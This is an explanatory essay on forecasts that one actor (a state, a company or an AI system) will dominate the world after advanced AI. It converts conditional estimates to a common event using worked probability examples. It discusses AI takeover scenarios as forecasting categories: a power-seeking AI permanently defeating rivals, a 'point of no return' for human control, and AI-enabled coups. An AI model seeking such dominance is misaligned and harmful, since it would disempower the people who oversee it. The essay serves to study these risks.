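# Comparing estimates that one actor will dominate after advanced AI: converting conditional probabilities to a common basis

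## What these estimates claim and why they cannot be compared as published

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how many actors will hold real power once machines outperform humans at most mental work. An actor can be a state, a company, or an AI system pursuing its own goals. Some forecasters have published probabilities that only one actor will hold real power, ranging from a few per cent to 75 per cent.

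Five of those estimates range from 6 to 75 per cent. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a forecaster's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives 17 per cent to one nation gaining an overwhelming lead and using it to control the future. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, 59 people answering *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gave 33 per cent to a world under a single top authority. Metaculus users also gave 6 per cent to one AI company dominating the world economy five years after human-level AI arrives, a figure shown in November 2025 beside a related question, will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* Traders on Manifold, a site for betting on future events, put 64 per cent on *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, where "sufficiently long" means long enough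 for that AI to become more powerful than any single government. The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis (2021) gives the same statement 75 per cent in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, last updated in March 2026.

Each of these estimates depends on some form of advanced AI being built, but the conditions differ. The forecaster on LessWrong treats superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, as all but certain and assigns no probability to a world that never builds it. The 33 per cent estimate is conditional on transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy on a very large scale. The 6 per cent estimate is conditional on human-level AI and covers the five years after it appears. Anthis and the Manifold traders judged an unconditional statement that there will be exactly one superintelligence, which can be true only if one is built. Because of these differences, the gap between 6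 and 75 per cent does not show a twelvefold disagreement.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Each forecaster sets their own test for it, and the tests differ considerably. Anthis requires a single system at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement, so a program that writes and calculates better than anyone but cannot control a robot's hands would fail. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Anthis sets the threshold at ten times smarter than the average human, but notes in a footnote that "times" is vague because an IQ score above 1,000 is practically meaningless.

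The takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to vastly more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, unless a forecaster says otherwise. On Metaculus, 357 people have estimated the gap between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, and their combined estimate is 28.1 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly ten years. In their paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an endpoint that may come earlier. Their takeoff ends once an AI acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, whether or not it is superintelligent. Two forecasters can therefore both say "fast takeoff" and mean different periods.

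One reason takeoff could affect who ends up in charge is feedback. If the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* claims, the leader's margin can only grow, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. A nation would have such an advantage if it could disable every other country's military, including nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation.

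The research organisation Forethought makes an economic version of the case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Two economies that both double every 30 years keep the same ratio. If growth instead speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one grows faster, and a modest lead becomes a commanding one. Forethought considers this less likely for a single company than for a country, though still "strikingly plausible".

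Both arguments need a leader who stays ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect there to be one. But in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they acknowledge that competing companies might improve their systems at the same pace, with no AI pulling ahead. They also say they chose a story with one AI partly because it is easier to write.

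A unipolar outcome is a future in which one actor is more powerful than all others combined. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest. The actors need not be human. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a stable world of many AIs that compete and cooperate, perhaps copying themselves until they reach the limit of available energy. A singleton is similar to a unipolar outcome but not identical. *Babbling on singleton governance*, which points to an essay by Bostrom, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, so a world government founded by treaty would qualify.

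An actor can also hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it. In one of the stories in *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a state builds superintelligence first and could make the rest of the world obey, but decides to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. The forecaster classifies that story as multipolar.

### Why the number of actors matters

What governments should do now depends partly on which outcome they expect or want. According to the same LessWrong forecast, a state that wants to dominate needs secrecy, speed, heavy spending on military research and extreme hawkishness, while states that want a balance of power need inspections, transparency and agreements among the nuclear powers. It is hard to see how a state could do both at once, since secrecy undermines inspections. The forecaster also expects a unipolar outcome to leave complete power in a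 few hands, with a higher risk of lasting authoritarian rule.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the question in terms of the safety of humanity as a whole. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, the chance that the winner is aligned is 10 per cent. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be allies, and people may be able to keep some influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the outcome in which many systems survive.

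They acknowledge the main weakness in their argument, which is that many AIs might fight one another endlessly and harm humans in the process. In that case, betting on a single AI could be safer. The comparison also assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If rival laboratories train their systems in similar ways and make the same mistakes, alignment may succeed everywhere or fail everywhere, and a thousand AIs would give humanity roughly the same 10 per cent chance as one.

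A reader who believes the 75 per cent estimate and a reader who believes the 6 per cent estimate have reason to worry about different things and to back different policies. It would be a pity if they disagreed only because of how the estimates are worded.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability, written P(U | F), is the chance that U happens given that F happens. An unconditional probability, P(U), is the chance that U happens whether or not F does.

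Take a commuter, Ana, who says: "If the train drivers strike tomorrow, there's an 80 per cent chance I'll be late." Her colleague Ben says there is a 15 per cent chance that Ana will be late. They seem to be miles apart. But suppose Ana also thinks that a strike has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that on a normal day she has an 8 per cent chance of being late. The law of total probability combines her three numbers:

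P(U) = P(U | F)P(F) + P(U | not F)P(not F)

Here U is "Ana is late" and F is "the drivers strike", so

P(late) = 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.08 + 0.072 = 0.152.

Ana and Ben agree almost exactly. The law is easier to trust if you count days. Out of 1,000 such days, 100 have a strike, and Ana is late on 80 of them. The other 900 have no strike, and she is late on 72 of them. That makes 152 late days in 1,000. The same calculation works with more than two cases, such as a takeoff lasting months, years or decades, as long as the cases cover every possibility and do not overlap.

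Calculating an unconditional probability takes three numbers: the probability of the outcome if the condition holds, the probability of the condition, and the probability of the outcome if the condition fails. A forecaster who publishes a conditional estimate has usually supplied only the first. Suppose Ben knows that Ana has an 80 per cent chance of being late if there is a strike, and that the chance of a strike is 10 per cent, but not how often she is late otherwise. Her overall chance of being late could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if she is never late without a strike, to 98 per cent, if she always is. The width of that range, 90 points, is the probability that there is no strike. A conditional estimate therefore determines the unconditional one only when the condition is close to certain. When the condition is unlikely, the estimate alone gives little information about the unconditional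 probability, however precise it looks.

Sometimes the missing number is easy to supply. If U cannot happen without F, the second half of the formula is zero, leaving only a multiplication. For example, an AI system cannot come to dominate the world if nobody ever builds a capable one. But one actor might dominate without a fast takeoff, so multiplying a "given fast takeoff" estimate by the chance of a fast takeoff leaves out the probability of one actor dominating after a slow takeoff.

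### Different beliefs or different questions

Suppose now that Ben says 30 per cent. He accepts that Ana is late on 80 per cent of strike days and 8 per cent of other days, so he must put the chance of a strike at about 31 per cent (0.80 × 0.31 + 0.08 × 0.69 ≈ 0.30). This time the disagreement is real, but it is about whether the train drivers will strike, so arguing about Ana's habits will not settle it. Estimates about AI and power can differ for the same reason. Two people may agree completely on what happens after AGI and still publish very different unconditional probabilities, because one expects AGI soon and the other doubts that it will come this century.

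Published estimates can differ because people believe different things or because they have answered different questions. Anthis calls the second case a verbal dispute. If someone objects to one of his answers by relying on a different definition, he sees no reason to lower his probability.

Some of the gaps between the five figures reflect different beliefs, and others reflect different questions. Anthis and the Manifold traders responded to the same sentence, and Anthis clarified its meaning in the market's comments, so the 11 points between 64 and 75 per cent are probably about as close to a pure difference of belief as these estimates offer. Even so, the sentence defines superintelligence so loosely that they may have understood it differently. One person could hold both Metaculus figures, 6 and 33 per cent, without contradiction, because the first requires a company to dominate the economy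 within five years of AGI, while the second allows a single top authority of any kind and decades for it to emerge.

Estimates can differ because they are for different questions or because forecasters disagree. To separate these causes, we can convert every estimate into a probability of the same event, such as one actor gaining and using a decisive strategic advantage before 2100. If the estimates move closer together, the difference in questions explains that part of the original gap. The remaining gap may reflect real disagreement, though errors in the conversion can also contribute to it.

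Most of the work lies in the conditions, and there are four kinds to undo:

- **A fast takeoff.** The forecaster supposes that AI goes from human level to far beyond it in months or less. Undoing this takes a probability of a fast takeoff and also a view on who wins after a slow one, which people who publish the first estimate often leave out.
- **AGI, or AGI by a date.** Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein pose their whole problem this way, as the chance of a unipolar outcome given at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI. The condition can look safe enough to ignore, but it is not certain. Among 156 people who answered Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the median date was February 2039, with about 10 per cent of the probability after 2100.
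- **No catastrophe.** Here the forecaster sets aside human extinction and permanent disempowerment. This condition overlaps with the outcome itself, because a catastrophe may end with one AI ruling alone. The LessWrong forecaster counts such a world as a catastrophe and keeps it out of the unipolar total, while someone who cares only about how many actors remain would put it in.
- **None stated.** Anthis attaches "conditional on no AGI or population collapse" to more than a dozen other predictions on his list, from flying cars to a landing on Mars, yet the prediction of a single superintelligence has no condition. Perhaps he folded in the chance that nobody ever builds one, or perhaps the condition seemed too obvious to write down. The Manifold market took over his wording and the ambiguity with it. In the comments Anthis confirmed that several superintelligences with no singleton would settle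 the market as "no", but he did not address a world that never has any.

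## Which outcome is being estimated

Removing the condition from an estimate changes which futures it covers, but not the event being estimated. Imagine a forecaster, Clara, who is certain that somebody will build superintelligence before 2100, so her estimates are the same with or without that condition. She can still accept both the Manifold traders' 64 per cent and the LessWrong forecaster's 17 per cent, because they describe different events. In 64 of every 100 futures, she expects a single AI to become more powerful than any one government. In 17 of those 64, a nation controls the AI and uses it to rule everyone else. In the other 47, the AI obeys nobody, its owners never use it against the rest of the world, or several governments acting together can still hold it in check.

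Before anyone adjusts for takeoff speed or arrival dates, then, the estimates have to be about the same thing.

### Who dominates

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes the agency at the top of the world order as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

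Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider far fewer candidates for the dominant actor. Their "polarity problem" concerns only AI systems that seek power for themselves, and they use "unipolar outcome" to mean a future shaped by a single superintelligence. A president who conquered the world with obedient AI would not fit that description, though nearly everyone would call the result unipolar.

If dominance means producing more economic output than everybody else combined, then when a company dominates from inside one country, that country dominates too, and so does any coalition it belongs to. So nobody should give the company a higher probability of dominating than the country, or the country a higher probability than the coalition. Forethought's view that a company is a less likely winner than a country nearly follows from this arithmetic.

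The order breaks down when the measure is control. If a company dictates to its own government, that government does not rule the world. A coalition whose members can refuse one another's requests has several decision-makers, however large its joint economy. In the route Forethought considers most likely, the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips until they outgrow authoritarian countries. Whether that would leave one actor in charge depends on how much the allies could still refuse Washington. For control, it makes sense to treat a company, a state and an AI system as mutually exclusive alternatives and add their probabilities.

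### Holding an advantage, using it and keeping it

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to dominate the world, and an actor can have it without using it. The United States never tried to conquer the world while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, and people still argue over whether it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities faster than the Soviet Union could recover. One reason for doubt is that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a huge part of its territory and army. In 1944, someone could consistently have given a 40 per cent probability that one country would be able to dominate the world and a 5 per cent probability that one country would do it.

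The outcomes also differ in how long dominance must last. Bostrom's singleton can fend off challengers, so a week of supremacy would not qualify. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers an actor who has no defence ready. The Manifold traders are betting on a lone superintelligence for "a sufficiently long period", and other forecasters don't specify a duration. Forethought describes how expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. Unless the race for space is winner-takes-all, though, expansion would let an already dominant country lock in its position but would not make an ordinary country dominant.

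Building the first AGI is also a different outcome from dominance, since a lead can shrink or fail to translate into power. Metaculus users in 2026 put 87 per cent on a for-profit company building the first AGI and 11 per cent on a government project. The 87 per cent can be compared with the 6 per cent forecast for one company dominating the world economy. Even if the dominant company were always the one that built the first AGI, a company that built it would go on to dominate in at most 6 out of 87 cases, or about 7 per cent. This figure is rough because it treats two partly different crowds as one forecaster.

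### The shared event

The event to which every estimate will be converted is that, before 2100, one actor gains and uses a decisive strategic advantage.

In this definition, "uses" excludes a state that could subdue everyone but chooses not to. "Gains" excludes a world government formed by treaty, because no actor conquered the others to form it. The domination need not last, because few forecasters state a duration and we would have to guess one for the rest. An actor is anything with a single centre of decision, so a coalition counts only if its central body can bind its members.

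The event has a narrow count and a wide count. The narrow count includes only futures in which humans control the dominant actor, for example through a government or a company. The wide count adds futures in which an AI system dominates on its own. Whether those additional futures belong under catastrophe instead is a question for the estimates that assume no catastrophe. One complication is that the same future could qualify twice: a state takes over the world in 2050 and its own AI overthrows it in 2060. Sorting each future by the first actor to dominate avoids double counting, and then

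P(wide) = P(narrow) + P(an AI system dominates first).

Suppose a forecaster gives 12 per cent to human-controlled domination and 15 per cent to an AI dominating first. The narrow count includes only the first outcome and comes to 12 per cent. The wide count includes both and comes to 27 per cent, more than twice as much. The forecaster could defensibly publish either number as "my probability of a unipolar outcome".

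### Conversion by containment

Often no formula can convert the probability of one event into the probability of another, but logic still sets a limit. If event A implies event B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B), because B happens whenever A does. Ana, the commuter, cannot be more likely to arrive over an hour late than to arrive late.

Suppose Clara gives a 30 per cent probability to one actor *holding* a decisive advantage before 2100. An actor must hold an advantage to use it, so her probability of the shared event, one actor using such an advantage, is at most 30 per cent. If she also thinks a holder would use it two times in three, her probability of the shared event is 20 per cent.

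Conversely, an estimate for only part of the shared event gives a minimum for the whole event. If Clara puts 17 per cent on one nation gaining and using an overwhelming lead, her probability for the shared event is at least 17 per cent, and it is higher if she thinks a company or an AI might do the same.

The limits apply only within one person's beliefs, so Clara's 30 per cent does not limit what Ben may think. A conditional estimate can serve as a minimum only after it is multiplied by the probability of its condition. If Clara gives a 17 per cent chance of one nation dominating *given AGI*, and a 50 per cent chance of AGI, her minimum is 8.5 per cent.

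The following table applies the rule to the variants above, with each of them dated before 2100.

| Event | Relation to the shared event, wide count | What its probability gives |
|---|---|---|
| One actor holds a decisive advantage, used or not | Contains it | A maximum |
| One human-run state gains and uses such an advantage | Lies inside it, and inside the narrow count | A minimum for both counts |
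| One AI system permanently defeats everyone else | Lies inside it, outside the narrow count | A minimum for the wide count |
| A singleton in Bostrom's sense | Contains every lasting case, plus world governments by consent | A maximum for lasting domination only |
| One AI is more powerful than any single government | Overlaps | No limit |
| One company dominates the world economy | Overlaps | No limit |
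| One AI system accounts for over half of world output | Overlaps | No limit |
| A given actor builds AGI first | Overlaps | No limit |

The fifth row is the event that Anthis and the Manifold traders judged. An AI can be stronger than the United States but weaker than the United States, China and Europe together. One state could also conquer the world with a dozen superintelligences, in which case the shared event would occur and the statement they judged would be false.

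In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 6 per cent chance that an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI, on a question posted by will_aldred. In January 2025 they had given 10 per cent, with the middle half of forecasts between 5 and 26 per cent. A company that had overpowered every government on Earth would be a military power in any ordinary sense. So anyone who accepts the 6 per cent should give at most 6 per cent to a company using a decisive advantage and still holding its position five years after AGI. The forecast sets no limit for later dates.

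Both company questions also assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. They belong to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions in which forecasters suppose this unless a question is worded otherwise. Metaculus users put extinction five years after AGI at 1 per cent. On that estimate the supposition barely matters, since 6 per cent of 99 per cent still rounds to 6 per cent. The organiser who announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put his own p(doom), his probability of an AI catastrophe, at around 60 per cent, and on that figure the supposition would matter a lot.

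### The 33 per cent and the 6 per cent

*Will transformative AI result in a singleton* resolves yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI, more than half of world economic output "can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system". Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted this rule in an online comment. To count as transformative, AI must bring growth to 20 to 30 per cent a year. The rule is much narrower than the title, which makes the question look like the closest match on any forecasting site to Bostrom's concept. Read that way, the question would cover a single top authority of any kind and allow decades for one to emerge.

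One company's model could do most of the world's paid work, rented by millions of firms in 190 countries that still have their own parliaments, tax offices and armies. The answer to the question would then be yes, but there would be no singleton in Bostrom's sense. If a state instead subdued the planet using ten different AI systems, each responsible for a tenth of output, the answer would be no even though one state dominated. The 33 per cent estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of the shared event.

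The figure has also moved a lot. In October 2024 Metaculus showed 50 per cent from 54 forecasters, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 17 to 74 per cent. Pfau reported 45 per cent. By November 2025 Metaculus had 59 forecasters and showed 33 per cent. Five new forecasters could hardly have lowered the median by 17 points on their own, so some of the earlier ones had probably changed their minds.

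It is also unclear how the question resolves if transformative AI never comes. The title presupposes that it does, which makes the 33 per cent a conditional estimate. But as Pfau quotes it, the question resolves as "No otherwise", which would seem to cover a world without transformative AI by the scheduled date of 2050. Forecasters who read it that way have already lowered their estimates to allow for that possibility. When 161 people had answered the Metaculus question on the arrival of transformative AI, their median was November 2039 and their upper quartile January 2060. A straight line between those points gives about a 63 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. If the 33 per cent already allows for the 37 per cent chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by then, the probability given that it does is 0.33 / 0.63, or about 52 per cent.

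Pfau guesses that a third of AI-related questions on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to shift his own probability by more than 10 points. For this question, the shift is closer to 20 points.

The 6 per cent is the median of 70 forecasters in November 2025 on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world*, whose full title specifies the world economy. In October 2024, the median of 32 forecasters was 7 per cent and the mean was 14.1 per cent, so a few people gave this outcome a much higher probability. The median was still 7 per cent that December and had fallen to 3 per cent by July 2025.

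At first sight the same website expects one AI to take over the economy with a probability of a third and one company to do so with a probability of a seventeenth. One way to reconcile them is to notice that the larger number presupposes explosive growth. Let q be the probability that growth reaches the transformative range within five years of AGI, and suppose that no company can dominate the world economy without it. Then

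0.33 × q = 0.06, so q ≈ 0.18.

A forecaster who thinks there is an 18 per cent chance of transformative growth soon after AGI can accept both figures. If the 33 per cent already includes the chance of no transformative AI, the 52 per cent replaces it and q falls to about 11 per cent.

Metaculus forecasts of world growth five years after AGI can be used to check whether q is that large. In 2026, the 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.41 per cent a year, with the middle half between 3.38 and 11.6 per cent, so less than a quarter of their probability lies above 20 per cent growth. The exact share depends on the shape of the curve beyond the upper quartile. With a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to the median and upper quartile, it is about 7 per cent. Multiplying 0.07 by 0.33 gives a probability of about 2 per cent for a dominant company. A fatter tail would bring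 this closer to 6 per cent.

Another Metaculus question implies a higher probability. Its 66 forecasters gave a median of 4.07 years for how long after AGI the world economy will first be 25 per cent bigger than in any earlier year, according to a February 2026 copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 1.24 years before AGI to 16.4 years after it. That median puts the chance within five years at a little over a half, which makes q about 52 per cent and the probability of a dominant company about 17 per cent, nearly three times the published figure.

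A typical forecaster seems unlikely to believe both that growth will be about 7 per cent five years after AGI and that a 25 per cent year will probably have happened by then. Perhaps different people answered the two questions, or perhaps those answering the second took it for granted that such a year will come and considered only the timing. Whatever the reason, q could be anywhere from 7 to 52 per cent on Metaculus' own evidence, which implies a 2 to 17 per cent chance of a dominant company. The published 6 per cent is within that range, so the clash becomes an unresolved disagreement about growth.

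The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

- **A system is treated as a company.** They can come apart in either direction. Several companies might run copies of the same system, or one company might own several systems. A government might also seize the developer, and Metaculus users gave 20 per cent in November 2025 to the US government taking control of an American AI company or project before 2029. Let c be the chance that a company dominates the economy when one system produces most of the output, and suppose it cannot dominate otherwise. The equation becomes 0.33 × q × c = 0.06. With q at 52 per cent, c would have to be about 35 per cent, which is not a strange thing to believe.
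- **The two five-year periods are treated as one.** One starts with AGI and the other with transformative AI. If explosive growth arrives four years after AGI, the company has a single year left in which to dominate, while the system has five. This makes 0.33 too high for the purpose, so q would have to be larger.
- **No company dominates without explosive growth.** A company could come to control the economy in a world growing at 7 per cent, by buying up everything else or by political means. Allowing for this makes the required q smaller.
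- **One crowd is treated as one mind.** The median forecaster on one question need not be the median forecaster on another, and only 35 people answered the question about growth.

### When the answer is a share of people

Some surveys that seem to belong in this comparison do not, because they ask about a different outcome. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy specialists how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses. Of these, 46 per cent expected concentration, meaning two or three actors able to build such systems, and 54 per cent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors.

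The 46 per cent is the share of respondents who leaned towards concentration, not a probability of concentration. Each respondent moved a slider along a scale from 0 to 100, with two or three capable actors at one end and dozens at the other, and Brandt and Segal counted how many people ended up on each side of 50. Someone certain that there would be ten developers would have put the slider somewhere between the ends, as would someone who had no idea. The slider's position therefore shows how many actors a person expects, but not how confident they are.

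Even if everyone on the concentrated side thought concentration at least 50 per cent likely and everyone on the other side thought it at most 50 per cent likely, the average probability could be anywhere from 23 to 73 per cent. It would be about 23 per cent if the 46 per cent on the concentrated side put the probability at 50 per cent and the other 54 per cent put it at zero (0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0). It would be about 73 per cent if the 46 per cent were certain of concentration and the rest put the probability at 50 per cent (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5). The answers clustered towards the two ends, with only 10 per cent of them between 40 and 60, but this shows that respondents expected very different numbers of developers, not how sure they were. Brandt and Segal suggest that some of the split may come from respondents understanding diffusion in different ways.

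The share also depends heavily on who answered. The Council recruited respondents from its own members and those of a network of partner institutes, and 84 per cent of those who gave their details were based in North America. Only 32 per cent of the 95 respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57 per cent of the 129 aged between 35 and 64, so a younger sample would have reversed the headline result.

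Even a true probability would help little, because it would be for the wrong event. No position on the slider represents one actor. Two or three leaders in 2035 could balance one another for the rest of the century, or one of them could defeat the others in 2040, and both futures would have looked equally concentrated to a respondent thinking about 2035. Also, 43 per cent of respondents thought that a binding international treaty would concentrate capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have had Cold War arms control in mind. A world with a few developers working under a treaty would be close to the concentrated end of the scale, even if nobody dominated.

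## Estimates that assume AGI arrives, or arrives by a given date

Someone who expects one actor to dominate after AGI could mean at least four things. Dominance might be likely if AGI ever arrives, or only if it arrives by a certain date. It might be likely within some number of years of AGI. Or it might be likely by a calendar date such as 2100, allowing for the chance that AGI never comes. One person can give a different probability for each.

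Marta, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 35 per cent chance of arriving between 2036 and 2100, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100. "Dominance" here means the shared event on the wide count.

| When AGI arrives | Chance of that | Chance of dominance if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2036 to 2100 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
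| Not before 2100 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |

The products add up to 0.2715, so Marta's unconditional probability is about 27 per cent. The 1 per cent in the bottom row allows for a state that conquers the world with some other technology. Her beliefs also give her three other numbers to publish:

- Given AGI by 2035, 40 per cent. This is the one that would make the headline.
- Given AGI at any time before 2100, about 32 per cent (0.27 / 0.85).
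- Within ten years of AGI, given that it arrives, about 24 per cent, if three quarters of the takeovers come in the first decade (0.75 × 0.32).

In symbols, if A₁, A₂ and so on are arrival periods that do not overlap and U is dominance, the conversion is

P(U) = P(U | A₁)P(A₁) + P(U | A₂)P(A₂) + … + P(U | no AGI)P(no AGI).

Keeping only the first term gives 20 per cent, which would be right if nobody could ever dominate after AGI arrived in 2036 or later. That seems unlikely, since whatever makes dominance possible in 2035 would probably still make it possible in 2036. Multiplying Marta's 40 per cent by the chance that AGI ever arrives gives 34 per cent (0.40 × 0.85), which is too high because it applies her view of early AGI to late AGI as well. If she had published only her 40 per cent and her 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, her unconditional probability could be anywhere from 20 to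 70 per cent.

Forecasters tend to publish figures for AGI "by 2035" and "by 2100". These periods overlap, so the figures should not be added, and the estimate for the later years has to be found by subtraction. Marta gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and an 85 per cent chance by 2100. If she had published a 40 per cent chance of dominance given AGI by 2035 and 32 per cent given AGI by 2100, her estimate for arrivals between those dates would be (0.32 × 0.85 − 0.40 × 0.50) / 0.35, or about 20 per cent. Subtraction also exposes inconsistencies. Anyone who shares her arrival probabilities and her 40 per cent cannot give only 20 per cent to dominance given AGI by 2100, because that implies a total of 17 per cent, and arrivals by 2035 alone contribute 20 per cent.

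### Counting from AGI instead of from the calendar

An estimate measured from AGI's arrival must be combined with a forecast of when AGI will arrive to give a calendar estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander gives both in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI to a "point of no return", after which humans could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this will take less than three years, 50 per cent less than ten and 75 per cent less than fifty. This point is close to the one at which AI gains a decisive advantage, though Alexander does not specify whether one system or many would hold it.

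If the length of the gap is independent of the date of AGI, his forecasts imply only about a one-in-three chance of the point of no return by 2044, ten years after 2034. This estimate spreads his probability evenly within each quarter of each forecast. The chance would be even if early AGI and short gaps always went together. It is lower when they are independent because his long gaps are too long for early AGI to offset. For example, AGI in 2027 followed by a 30-year gap puts the point of no return in 2057, while AGI in 2040 leads to it by 2044 only if the gap is about four years or less.

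Alexander's reasons suggest a figure between a third and a half. He thinks AI speeding up AI research could bring AGI forward and shorten what comes after it, while a shortage of computing power could delay both. So the two quantities are probably correlated, but not perfectly.

### Early arrival and late arrival

If the chance of dominance were the same whenever AGI came, Marta could multiply it by the chance of AGI and add the small term for dominance without AGI. She needs separate periods because she thinks early AGI favours a single actor. The opposite view is also reasonable. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and seizures of power at Forethought, has made arguments for both views in several long interviews, although he mostly presents them as reasons to worry and doesn't tie them to dates.

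Early arrival may favour one actor, partly because few rules would be in place. In a July 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that the United States had no interest in regulating AI companies and was doing a poor job of constraining its president. With more time, governments might pass transparency laws, or companies might have their AI systems audit each other for hidden loyalties. More time would also help rivals, whereas AGI next year would arrive while the American lead was still large. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that export controls on chips would plausibly leave China quite far behind. But in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he called denying powerful AI to autocracies a delaying tactic, because China will eventually develop its own and sell it to them.

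There are also reasons to think late arrival favours one actor:

- The cost of developing the best AI was roughly tripling every year in mid-2025, by Davidson's account, and the world's annual output of AI chips was worth less than a trillion dollars. If a single development project comes to cost a trillion, only one company may be able to afford it. Davidson compares this with chip manufacturing, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has come to dominate production of the smallest chips.
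- Governments may take over. In 2026 Metaculus users put the median date for an American-style Manhattan or Apollo project to build AGI at February 2028, with the middle half of forecasts between July 2026 and July 2033. AGI in 2027 would more likely come from one of several competing companies, and AGI in 2035 might come from a project that had pooled a country's chips, data and researchers.
- Seizing power by force is easier once machines have replaced soldiers. Davidson notes that AI is much better at writing code than at controlling robots. AGI in 2028 would find armies full of people who can refuse an order, and AGI in 2050 might not.

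None of these arguments is strong enough to settle the direction. The cost argument depends on spending continuing to triple, and Davidson allows that the race could end with two rival companies spending half a trillion each. The regulation argument holds only if governments use extra time well, but he also thinks that norms favouring democracy have eroded over recent decades, and extra time could mean more erosion. Early arrival may also be a sign of a fast takeoff, which has its own effect on who wins. Running the conversion in both directions is safer than choosing one.

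### How far the arrival dates differ

The weights on each period depend on who is forecasting AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

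The 2050 figure is easy to misread, because it applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The year by which AGI becomes more likely than not is therefore around 2057, reading along a straight line between the last two points. (These are group medians, which should not strictly be multiplied, so the results are rough.)

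On Metaculus the dates are far earlier. In 2026 about 1,900 forecasters had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, about 1,800 forecasters had a median of 3 September 2027. These dates need no correction like the one for 2050, because forecasters can put probability on AGI not arriving before the question closes. When 1,741 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), only 1.4 per cent of their probability lay beyond 2199.

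Each of these milestones is something different:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote words the test differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.
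- Metaculus' general system must pass four tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. It must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to unmask it, and assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari when given suitable robotic hardware. It must also average at least 90 per cent on a large set of knowledge questions, with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.
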